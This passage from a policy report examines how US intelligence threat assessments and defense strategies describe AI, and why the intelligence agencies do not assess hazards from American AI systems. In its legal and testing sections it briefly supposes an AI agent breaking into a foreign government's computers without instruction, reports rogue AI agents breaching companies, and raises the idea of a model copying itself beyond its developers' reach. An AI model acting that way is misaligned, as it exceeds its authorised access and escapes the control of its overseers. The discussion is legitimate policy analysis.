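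A small change in wording moved one item between categories. In 2024 the agencies gave a full sentence to China's pursuit of AI for smart cities, mass surveillance, health care, drug discovery and "intelligent weapons platforms", which counts as an adversary's tool. In 2025 they attached nearly the same list to the sentence about the boom, which counts as race because the boom comes first. With the older wording, the totals would have been eight adversary's tool sentences and seven race sentences instead of an even split.

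The Russia chapter is mostly about war. Moscow was using early AI applications "on and off the battlefield", including anti-drone equipment in Ukraine. The agencies expected this experience to improve Russian tactics in any future conflict with the United States or its NATO allies.

In 2025, the agencies did not describe AI as property to guard from theft, even though American officials often complain about Chinese theft. Directly below the paragraph on Chinese AI, they wrote that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property to "leapfrog over technological hurdles", but they didn't say that any of it was AI.

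### What the arrangement does to the description

The foreword to the 2025 edition explains that the agencies set out threats "by actor or perpetrator". Criminals and terrorists come first, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and then cooperation among the four countries. This structure leaves no section for AI topics that do not involve a perpetrator, such as faulty American AI systems or the general pace of the technology.

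The 2024 edition allows a check on this, because it has both country chapters and general sections.

| Part of the 2024 edition | Adversary's tool | Race | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country chapters | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Everywhere else | 4 | 1 | 6 |

All six descriptive sentences are outside the country chapters. The same agencies wrote both parts at the same time, so a change of president can't explain the difference between them. The country chapters didn't necessarily force analysts to write differently, since they would naturally put general remarks in general sections. But when the general sections disappeared in 2025, so did remarks of that kind.

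In 2025 the agencies also took other dangers that had no enemy behind them and either linked them to a foreign government or left them out. In 2024 they had discussed pandemics in a section on health security, where they listed deforestation and the wildlife trade among the causes of new diseases. In 2025 they moved the subject to the China chapter, under "Biosecurity", and emphasized Beijing's secrecy about COVID-19. Extreme weather had its own section in 2024. A year later, the China chapter described melting Arctic ice as an opportunity for shipping and energy.

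Organizing the 2025 assessment by perpetrator only partly explains why it leaves out hazards from AI. Officials chose that organization, and a new administration with different views on climate and health may have wanted both the new order and the omissions. Including a general section doesn't guarantee coverage of these hazards either, since the 2024 assessment had one that didn't describe any hazards from AI. Legal limits on assessing American companies would have discouraged some such descriptions however the assessment was organized. A list of perpetrators also leaves room to discuss criminals' use of AI, yet the 2025 chapter on criminals and terrorists doesn't mention AI, even where it covers ransomware.

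The arrangement of the assessments also affects how important AI looks. Small Wars Journal's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI)* (2026) concluded that the agencies had raised AI from a supporting capability to a central driver of "power and risk", and Defense One described AI as far more prominent in 2026 than in the two years before. Sentence counts barely support this. The assessments had 18 sentences on AI in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 19 in 2026, even counting the whole of the 2026 subsection. The change in 2026 was mainly that AI got its own heading, whereas in 2024 it had shared a section with stealth materials and synthetic biology.

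### The rise and disappearance of AI disinformation

The assessments covered foreign influence on elections before they linked it to AI. Coats raised Russian interference in his 2017 testimony without mentioning AI. Coda Story reported that he later said the intelligence agencies were worried about foreign deepfakes and that these would become harder to handle as machine learning improved. The report was apparently about the 2019 assessment.

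By 2024 the theme was well established, with five of that year's 18 sentences on AI concerning propaganda, fakes or influence over public opinion. But the U.S. Intelligence Community did not state outright that AI would be used to interfere in American elections. It left readers to infer the connection from neighboring sentences. In the China chapter, a sentence about experiments with generative AI comes just before one about TikTok accounts that reportedly targeted candidates in the 2022 midterms, and the Russia chapter has a similar pair.

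At the hearing, Brett Holmgren, then head of intelligence at the State Department, said that generative AI would "lower the barrier" for actors with few resources to interfere in elections, according to Defense One. William Burns, the director of the CIA, said that groups in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, talked about Russian influence efforts in Ukraine.

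Disinformation accounted for four of the 14 sentences about AI in the 2025 assessment, or 29%, compared with 28% the year before. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that China's army probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. Pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to divide Americans over drug use, immigration and abortion. The agencies also expected AI to help Beijing avoid detection. They wrote that Russian deepfakes were meant to "spread misinformation, conduct malign influence operations, and stoke further fear". Defense One incorrectly reported that the assessment did not describe the deepfakes' intent.

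By 2025, the threat assessments had dropped their section on digital authoritarianism and their forecast about generative AI and critics abroad. Their only remaining mentions of AI as a tool of repression were two passing references to mass surveillance. The 2026 assessment also dropped the discussion of disinformation.

Defense One offers a political explanation for the omission. It reported that over the previous two years, Republicans and the Trump administration had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, forced universities to end monitoring programs, and closed an office at the State Department. Analysts may have left the subject out because they knew it was unwelcome, or they may have had fewer cases to report because fewer people were looking for them. Defense One has no evidence that anyone ordered the omission, and the agencies have not explained it.

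The change of president fits the timing only in part. The 2025 edition came out two months after Trump took office and still had the four sentences. Work on much of that text may have begun before the new officials arrived, which would explain why the subject wasn't dropped at once.

Two other explanations are weaker. Interest in election interference may have fallen after the presidential election, but 2026 was a midterm year, and the agencies had discussed the 2022 midterms. Moving AI into a technology section may have separated it from Russian propaganda, but the agencies had included Russian deepfakes in the technology section in 2024.

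Analysts might also have decided that AI fakes did less damage than they had feared, but one would expect them to report such a useful finding to Congress. Allies were still interested in the issue. The day before the 2026 assessment came out, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Politics remains the most likely reason for the change, but the evidence is circumstantial.

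### The editions by year

The 2016 figures cover the "Cyber and Technology" chapter. An empty cell means there is no figure or description for that edition. The last column counts sentences about deepfakes, which are counted twice because each also has one of the seven labels. Domestic misuse and supplier risk have no columns because no sentence in the three counted editions fits them.

| Year | Arrangement | Adversary's tool | Race | Guarded property | Hazard | Descriptive | AI used for influence or fakes |
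|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Topics, then regions | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2017 | Topics first, with a technology chapter | | | | | | |
| 2018 | Topics and regions, with technology a topic | | | | | | |
| 2019 | | | | | | | |
| 2020 | No report | | | | | | |
| 2021 | | | | | | | |
| 2022 | Countries, then topics | | | | | | |
| 2023 | Countries first, with technology a topic | | | | | | |
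| 2024 | Countries, then topics | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 2025 | By actor | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

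## Why the intelligence agencies do not assess American AI systems

In March 2026 the intelligence agencies gave Congress two sentences on AI as a hazard, and neither attributed the hazard to an American system. The law restricts spying on American companies, but the agencies can still read whatever AI companies publish about their models and accept whatever information the companies volunteer. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) has also had orders to measure how well American models can hack.

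Neither Congress nor a president has publicly told any agency to assess whether American AI systems are dangerous in themselves and report its findings. Presidents have set other priorities, and analysts have traditionally written about foreign countries.

### What counts as intelligence

A faulty AI model in a California data center does not fit the legal definition of either "foreign intelligence" or "counterintelligence" in the National Security Act of 1947, as amended. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023), which gives the current text, defines foreign intelligence as "information relating to the capabilities, intentions, or activities of foreign governments", foreign organizations or foreign persons, or international terrorist activities. It defines counterintelligence as protection against spying, sabotage and assassination by foreigners or people working for them, and against international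 terrorism.

"National intelligence" is a wider term. Until December 2004 it meant intelligence of interest to more than one department, and it excluded the FBI's counterintelligence and law enforcement work unless the head of the CIA and the Attorney General agreed otherwise. Congress then rewrote the definition, three years after the September 11 hijackers made their final preparations inside the United States. The term now covers "all intelligence, regardless of the source from which derived", wherever the agencies gather it, if it concerns more than one agency and involves "threats to the United States, its people, property, or interests", weapons of mass destruction, or anything else that affects national or homeland security.

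If an American model copied itself onto other companies' computers and its developers couldn't remove it, that would surely bear on homeland security, and several departments would want to know. But the definition covers only "intelligence", which Congress wrote "includes foreign intelligence and counterintelligence". If those are the only two kinds, the 2004 change widened where agencies could gather information but still required a foreign subject. If there are other kinds, a report on the model could qualify.

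The wording slightly favors the wider reading. Congress used "means" to define foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and "includes" only for intelligence in general. Lawyers ordinarily take "includes" to introduce an incomplete list. But the wider reading would only permit the Director of National Intelligence to treat a report on an American hazard as national intelligence. It wouldn't require the Director to ask for one. The law behind the Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) doesn't settle the matter either, because Congress asked for "worldwide threats" without mentioning or excluding the United States.

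Of the intelligence agencies, the CIA has the least legal authority to assess American AI systems. By statute, its director has "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions" (Justia, *2020 US Code*, 2020). A commission led by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller examined the agency's powers in 1975, and its *Legal Analysis* concluded that all CIA functions "must relate in some way to foreign intelligence". A CIA paper on the safety of an American chatbot would fail that test unless it involved foreigners in some way. The ban on internal security functions is specific to the CIA, however, and the FBI and the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) exist partly to deal with domestic security.

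### What the agencies may learn about an American company

*Executive Order 12333*, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 and George W. Bush revised in 2008, sets the main rules for handling information about Americans. The rules protect "United States persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and any corporation formed in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls the corporation. An American AI company therefore has much the same protection as a citizen. So does the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, provided the Chinese government doesn't direct and control it.

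An agency may collect, keep or pass on information about a US person only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. According to ODNI's *CLPO Information Paper on 2008 Revision to EO 12333*, President Bush's revision left these basic protections unchanged. But the procedures must let agencies collect, keep and pass on several kinds of information, including anything public and anything the person consents to share. AI companies publish long reports on their own models' faults, and an analyst could read all of them while staying well within the law.

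The firm prohibition is on secret collection. Inside the United States, agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons". The NSA could not, for example, intercept an American AI laboratory's email to learn the results of its safety tests.

The order does narrow the subject as well as the methods. Reagan and Bush described the purpose of intelligence as protecting national interests "from foreign security threats". They also left two ways around this:

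- The agencies' list of duties ends with any other function related to intelligence activities that the president may direct, so a president could add American AI hazards in a single memorandum.
- The Director of National Intelligence can send "advisory tasking" to agencies outside the intelligence community, and their heads must respond "to the greatest extent possible".

With advisory tasking, the Director could ask the Commerce Department for its test results on American models and summarize them in the ATA, without sending an intelligence officer to a company. This wouldn't be much of a change, since the U.S. Intelligence Community prepared the 2026 edition with help from "the wider U.S. Government".

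### What the president asked for

Under Reagan's order, the president sets the agencies' priorities for collecting information. Trump set one for AI in section 4(e) of NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum. He ordered the Director to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", along with uses of AI and governance policies that threaten America's security, economy or competitiveness, and the Secretary of State to work out how to share the findings with allies.

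Prioritizing foreign AI doesn't rule out other work, but analysts' time is limited, and a director who assigned a team to American models would be using that time on something the president hadn't asked for. Most of the tasks Trump did give the Director on American AI involve buying models for the agencies, checking that they work, and helping companies prevent theft.

The 2026 threat assessment came out three months before Section 4(e), so the section can't explain that edition or any earlier one. It is more useful as a guide to the next edition, due in February 2027.

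### The custom of leaving American forces out

Intelligence analysts traditionally describe the other side. Comparing both sides is a separate activity called net assessment, and the Pentagon set up an office for it in 1973. An intelligence analyst might estimate how many missiles China could fire at an American air base in Japan. A net assessor would also ask how many of those missiles American defenses would stop and how fast crews could repair the runway.

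There are sensible reasons for this division. Intelligence officers often can't see American war plans, and commanders don't want another agency grading their forces. Analysts who graded American forces would also get drawn into budget fights.

Under this division, intelligence analysts cover Chinese AI models, but no one is clearly responsible for comparing their dangers with those of American models. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment was unlikely to do so because it studied military competition, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed in March 2025 and asked for a plan to rebuild it. Members of Congress therefore have no joint assessment to help them weigh the danger of falling behind China against the danger of an American system getting out of control.

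The agencies don't always follow this custom. In the 2026 ATA, they wrote that the United States has "a powerful and capable military", credited Trump's border policy with reducing migration, and reported that American operations had weakened al-Qa'ida and ISIS. They also judged that improvements to American satellites "probably will incentivize" competitors to pursue new weapons. That judgment assesses a side effect of an American technology through the foreign reaction to it. So does their sentence about America's AI lead driving other countries to build their own systems.

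The assessment mentions American strengths and successes, as well as American technology that foreigners respond to. It mostly leaves out failures of American technology that involve no foreigners. This makes it hard to argue that American systems are simply outside its subject, although an analyst could fairly reply that complimenting the armed forces in a foreword is not the same as assessing them.

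### The case for the limits and the case against

The best argument for the limits is what the CIA did when they were weak. The Rockefeller Commission's report devoted whole chapters to the CIA's interception of mail and to Operation CHAOS, in which the agency gathered information on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. CHAOS began with the legitimate intelligence question of whether foreign governments were behind the protests. CIA officers found little evidence that they were, but continued to collect information on Americans.

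The Senate committee under Frank Church, which investigated at about the same time, exposed a program closer to the AI case. For some thirty years, telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA copies of international telegrams. The companies cooperated voluntarily, but the senders had no say. AI companies have records of private conversations with enormous numbers of people. An intelligence agency that examined a model's safety would be working very close to those records, and a later president might use its access for another purpose. Besides, civilian engineers can test a model without the powers of a spy agency.

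Critics of the limits can point to the agencies' own judgment that the United States leads in AI. If the danger of losing control of an AI system grows with its abilities, that danger will usually appear first in an American system, which the threat assessment doesn't cover.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that rogue AI agents had breached companies a few weeks earlier. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in an incident involving OpenAI's systems. By September, members of both parties were demanding action in the House, according to *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026). The March assessment had given Congress only a general remark about keeping humans in control of machines. Intelligence analysts might not have predicted the breaches even with full access. But Congress uses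 the assessment to compare dangers, and it will be misled if it takes the list as complete.

Terrorism is a good test of both arguments because the agencies do write about attackers who live in the United States. In 2026 they judged that the most likely terrorist attack at home would come from "U.S.-based lone offenders". They cited the New Orleans attack on New Year's Day 2025, which killed 15 people, and an attack on a pro-Israel gathering in Boulder, Colorado. They also described a 16-year-old from Virginia who drove a stolen vehicle into a New Jersey police car and tried to stab the officer.

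The teenager's foreign link is that he had consumed terrorist media and wanted to join ISIS. The agencies don't say that anyone abroad gave him orders. Every attacker in the terrorism section has some foreign link of this kind, and none belongs to a purely American movement.

The agencies warned about a danger inside the country without general permission to study Americans, which supports the case for the limits. But they covered one teenager and not the failures of American AI, so critics can fairly say that a foreign link evidently matters more than the size of the danger in deciding what the agencies cover.

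The example also weakens the legal explanation. If watching foreign propaganda is enough of a foreign link, so is an American AI system harming foreigners or provoking a foreign government, and the agencies could cover at least some AI accidents on that basis. CHAOS is a reason to worry about using weak foreign links to justify secret collection, but much less of a reason to keep published test results out of a report to Congress.

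### An American agent breaks into a foreign government's computers

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. Without being told to, the agent breaks into a foreign tax office's computers to get data it needs. Several American agencies could report on parts of this incident.

| Question | Who could answer it | On what authority |
|---|---|---|
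| Does the foreign government blame Washington, and will it retaliate? | CIA, NSA, State Department | Foreign intelligence duties in Executive Order 12333 |
| Did anyone at the laboratory commit a crime? | FBI | Criminal law |
| Why did the agent do it? | The laboratory, or CAISI if the laboratory agrees | Voluntary agreement |
| Would other American models do the same? | CAISI for the models it can test, but no agency has to tell Congress | Voluntary agreements |

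The foreign government's reaction is the easiest part for the intelligence agencies to cover. The CIA could learn about it from informants, the NSA from intercepted messages, and the State Department's intelligence bureau from open sources. The laboratory's name is information about a US person, so the agencies would normally replace it in their reports with a phrase like "a U.S. company". An agency that came across evidence of a federal crime would have to tell the Attorney General.

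The FBI might investigate a break-in by an AI system and find no crime. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". That wording describes a person using AI as a tool. The main computer crime law generally requires prosecutors to show that someone acted intentionally or knowingly, and the system's engineers may not have intended the break-in. Whether the investigation ended in charges or a closed file, Congress would not learn from it how likely the next break-in is.

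The ATA could therefore include a well-sourced judgment that the foreign government will probably retaliate and say almost nothing about why the break-in happened.

Suppose Chinese intelligence officers steal the same model. The theft is espionage, so it comes under counterintelligence, which the FBI coordinates inside the United States and the CIA abroad. If the Chinese government then runs the model in Shanghai, the model is one of its "capabilities", and American analysts can study everything about it, including its tendency to break into computers without instructions. They could warn Congress that China has an AI system it may not be able to control, even though that system is a copy of the American one.

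The agencies are used to covering foreign theft and hacking, but they don't necessarily do it well. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*.

### Who does examine American models

Most of the testing falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is outside the intelligence community. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

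By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The government therefore already has a good deal of information about American models, but that information doesn't reach Congress through the threat assessment.

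By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the US center for AI safety, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its evaluations. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described an office with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

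Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House wanted the staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the staff more influence and money. If the critics are right, the findings would also be less useful to intelligence analysts, who are supposed to be independent of policy.

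The NSA is the clearest exception to the intelligence agencies' practice of not assessing American AI systems. Trump's June order directs it to help develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and has its director decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This arrangement fits the rules on US persons because the companies consent, and it fits the NSA's existing job of protecting national security computer systems.

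The NSA measures what someone could do with a model. A test of hacking ability gives a high score to a model that is excellent at hacking but never accesses a computer without permission, and it may miss the problem with a mediocre one that constantly does. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as whether a system follows human values, to security against outside attack. It also warns that a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

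The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises another problem. The NSA's director helps set the secret threshold and then decides which models meet it, and nobody outside can catch mistakes. The federation wants the Defense Department to use government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The details of the current arrangement are hard to judge because the White House finalized the voluntary framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September.

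The NSA's AI Security Center has a different role, mostly protecting models. NSPM-11 directs it to work with "willing" companies to prevent theft, including "distillation" attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. The help can include threat information, background checks on staff, data center security and joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Those exercises could also reveal faults in a model's behavior, but that isn't their purpose.

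Other departments have smaller parts:

- **Energy Department.** It has the scientists to judge whether a model gives away dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons, and its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for this since 2024. Executive Order 12333 also makes it a source of technical expertise for the intelligence agencies.
- **DHS.** Its cybersecurity agency advises the NSA on the threshold and helps design the voluntary framework. It also helps run a clearinghouse for software flaws, which is about fixing the software that AI might attack.
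- **FBI.** It can examine a model as evidence or with the company's consent, but neither of Trump's June documents gives it a named role in testing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that the FBI and ODNI were to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. In the memorandum, the purpose of those relationships is to get the best models to government staff quickly.

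### Proposals to widen the mandate

Congress has so far added to the agencies' protective role. It passed the intelligence act for fiscal year 2026 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Section 6601 requires the NSA to issue guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government.

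The bills for fiscal year 2027 go a little further. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a version that would write the AI Security Center into law, expand its role and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. The committee listed AI "safety" among its aims, but proposed to pursue it by giving the agencies more money to use advanced models.

A provision in the Senate's version could matter more, although its description doesn't mention AI. The NSA's current job is to collect and analyze signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages. Section 501 would let its director "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate intelligence related to national security", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Since 2004, the National Security Act has given that last phrase,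 "intelligence related to national security", the same broad definition as "national intelligence". An agency with that authority and its own test results on American models would be well placed to write about the hazards, but it wouldn't have to. The CIA has long had nearly the same power to correlate and evaluate intelligence, and that hasn't led to a public assessment of American AI.

Other proposals concern testing or containment. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing AI systems to a bill called the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The Congressional Research Service also describes a 2025 bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft on transparency and security testing. The Service doesn't mention a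 role for the intelligence agencies in either. Mandatory tests would still produce better material for the Director of National Intelligence, who already has the power to request it.

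## AI in the National Security Strategies and defense strategies

The intelligence agencies have no clear instruction to assess American AI systems, but the Pentagon buys these systems and uses them in war. If an armed drone attacks the wrong vehicle, that is the Pentagon's failure, so its documents are a natural place to look for the hazards of American systems. The Pentagon describes these hazards, but not in its most publicized strategies. The National Defense Strategy (NDS) of January 2026 has one sentence on AI, which is about industrial production. The Pentagon's rules for weapons that might attack the wrong target date from 2012 and are now 24 pages long.

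### What two presidents wrote about AI

In his National Security Strategy (NSS) of October 2022, Biden presented technology as central to competition between the great powers and promised to invest in "trusted" AI for the armed forces. The first idea belongs in the race category. The second counts as descriptive under the rules because, although the word "trusted" suggests a worry about reliability, Biden didn't describe anything that an untrustworthy system might do.

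Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2025 presents AI mainly as an advantage to keep. It calls for American technology and standards to lead the world, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It also lists AI among the technologies that will decide future military power, and says cheap energy will help the United States stay ahead in it. The only risk from AI in these passages is that someone else will have more of it. They are all classified as "race", because the coding rules treat statements about keeping a lead the same as statements about losing one.

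### One sentence in the 2026 defense strategy

In the 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS), Jim Mattis, Trump's first Defense Secretary, framed AI as a race, promising broad investment in military uses of AI and autonomy to gain an advantage over rivals. In a descriptive passage of the 2022 NDS, Biden's Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, listed "trusted" AI among the technologies in which the Pentagon would follow commercial companies.

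Pete Hegseth's NDS of January 2026 has only one sentence on AI. In a passage about rebuilding the defense industry, Hegseth lists "adopting new advances in technology, like artificial intelligence (AI)" between empowering innovators and clearing away outdated regulations. He doesn't describe anyone being harmed or overtaken, so the sentence is descriptive, and nothing in the NDS falls into the other six categories.

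It is also the only sentence in the strategy with the word "technology", according to DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026). The outlet found the word in some form more than 70 times in the 2022 strategy and more than 20 times in the 2018 one. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that the two earlier strategies treated emerging technologies as "the cornerstone of American military dominance". Pettyjohn said that AI appears in the new one "for factories, not warfighting".

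The drop is too large to result from how the mentions were counted, but the exact figures are uncertain. Biden's officials published their nuclear review as an addendum to the 2022 strategy, and DefenseScoop doesn't say whether its 70 mentions include the addendum. The 2026 document has 34 pages and the average public NDS has 18, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* (2026), so lack of space doesn't explain the drop.

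The CSIS study is consistent with DefenseScoop's finding but does not confirm its numbers. It compares the three strategies by subject, from homeland defense and China to nuclear weapons and the size of the force, and has no heading for technology. CSIS also counted 47 references to the president.

The 2026 strategy barely discusses technology as a subject, or AI in particular, but it does cover specific defenses that rely on technology. Hegseth mentions Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, three times, and promises counter-drone systems and better cyber defenses.

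Summaries can add claims that the original leaves out. The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, which is about production and doesn't describe a military race. In an outline of the strategy that ChatGPT compiled, the purpose of adopting AI is to improve "defense production and warfighting advantage". A coder who worked from the outline might have found a military race in the strategy.

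### Why the silence means so little

An omission from the 2026 NDS doesn't show that the Pentagon has stopped thinking about a subject. CSIS found that the document doesn't mention Taiwan, yet in classified interim guidance in March 2025, Hegseth reportedly called preventing a Chinese seizure of the island the Pentagon's "sole pacing scenario", meaning the one war it should plan around. The administration had diplomatic reasons to avoid mentioning Taiwan, since internal debates about China reportedly delayed both the NSS and the NDS while trade negotiations continued.

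Those debates may also help explain why the strategy doesn't discuss a technology race with China. Pettyjohn objected that omitting technology "cedes the innovation race", which is a fair concern about spending because the NDS is supposed to guide what the Pentagon buys. But two weeks before the NDS came out, Hegseth had sent his commanders a separate AI strategy that is almost entirely about that race.

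Readers can infer little from the lack of any mention of AI hazards in the 2026 NDS, just as they can infer little from the lack of any mention of a race. In the 2026 threat assessment, 2 of the 19 sentences on AI were about hazards. As a rough calculation, suppose that Pentagon officials wrote about hazards at the same rate and that each sentence were independent of the others. A document with one sentence on AI would then have an 89% chance of mentioning no hazards. For a document with 18 such sentences, like the 2024 threat assessment, the chance would be about 14%. Real sentences aren't independent, but the difference is large enough that a lack of hazards is worth discussing for the 2024 assessment but not for the 2026 NDS.

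The public defense strategy may be a small part of what the Pentagon wrote. Congress asked for a classified version because it thought the public ones were failing to explain trade-offs clearly. Accepting some risk from AI in return for speed is one such trade-off. CSIS found it unclear whether the Trump administration had produced a classified version.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum from Hegseth dated 9 January. It is the Pentagon's third strategy for speeding up AI in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth uses the word "race" five times, once in the phrase "AI arms race". He refers to "our adversaries" and "the enemy" but never names China.

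He wants the armed forces to become an "AI-first" organization. Seven projects are to set the pace, and each must first be demonstrated within six months. One, Agent Network, would use AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. It had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Pentagon also expects suppliers to provide it with their newest models within 30 days of public release.

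A schedule like this leaves less time for finding faults. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting and hiring rules. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He does want constant experiments in the field, with feedback from users within days. This kind of testing may well find problems that a laboratory would miss, but soldiers will already be using the system when they find them.

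In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth says the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". This sentence drew the most attention.

He doesn't define alignment. An AI researcher would take "imperfect alignment" as a mild term for misalignment. On that reading, the head of the US military has acknowledged the hazard and decided to accept it. The Decoder read the phrase this way and reported that the Navy had repeated the trade-off in its own AI strategy.

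The phrase could also be ordinary office language. Hegseth would then be telling his staff not to wait until every department and policy is "aligned" before going ahead with a project. He uses the verb twice elsewhere in the memorandum, both times in this sense. He says the strategy is "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan and that existing policy guidance must align with the new instructions. The paragraph around the sentence is about adoption rates and the length of development cycles, and it doesn't mention how models behave.

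The technical reading still seems somewhat more likely. People don't often describe disagreement between offices as risks to weigh against losing a race, and anyone drafting an AI strategy in 2026 would have known the technical meaning. But the evidence is more evenly balanced than the press coverage suggests, and the sentence doesn't prove that the Pentagon has a considered view of misalignment.

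Under the coding rules, the sentence is labeled "race" on either reading, because being too slow is the first of the two dangers in the clause. This awkwardly leaves what may be the most direct reference to misalignment in any of these strategies out of the hazard column, so a coder should mention it in a note.

A clearer hazard, of a different kind, appears a few paragraphs later. Hegseth forbids models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with their ability to give "objectively truthful responses". An American system that gives false answers because of how its developers trained it is an own-system hazard, whatever one thinks of the politics. A coder could also argue for supplier risk, since the company did the tuning. Supplier risk certainly fits the next sentence, which says the department must use models without company policies that "may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth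 gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

In the memorandum, Hegseth describes American AI as defective if it is politically biased or restricted by its supplier. The word "safety" doesn't appear, and he doesn't mention models that misidentify targets or ignore orders, which another Pentagon document covers.

### Unintended engagements

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets rules for weapons that can act on their own. Its stated aim is to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to attack, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

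Suppose an officer launches a drone to search ten square kilometers for enemy tanks and destroy any it finds. The drone mistakes a farmer's tractor for a tank and blows it up. This is an own-system hazard because no enemy caused it and no American intended it, though military language makes it sound like an administrative error.

The first version of the directive, from November 2012, stated the same aim with the same phrase, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon was therefore writing rules for this hazard more than three years before James Clapper mentioned AI accidents in the 2016 threat assessment. When officials revised the directive in 2023, they added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on developing such weapons, Breaking Defense reported.

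The directive's definition of "failure" includes hazards such as human error, malfunctions and software coding errors, but also jamming, decoys and enemy cyberattacks. Engineers have good reason to group these causes, because the wrong target is destroyed either way and many of the same precautions help. Anyone classifying the risks in the directive has to separate them, because a failure caused by an enemy hacker counts as guarded property rather than a hazard.

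The department explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and that the lowest possible risk would mean never attacking anything. Hegseth's sentence about speed and alignment involves a similar tradeoff, but only the directive comes with procedures for deciding what is acceptable.

Under those procedures, a weapon must be designed to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask the operator for further instructions. Trained operators need clear ways to switch functions on and off. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed or expected. Before a weapon enters service, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct such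 behavior. Later software changes require new tests to confirm that safety features still work.

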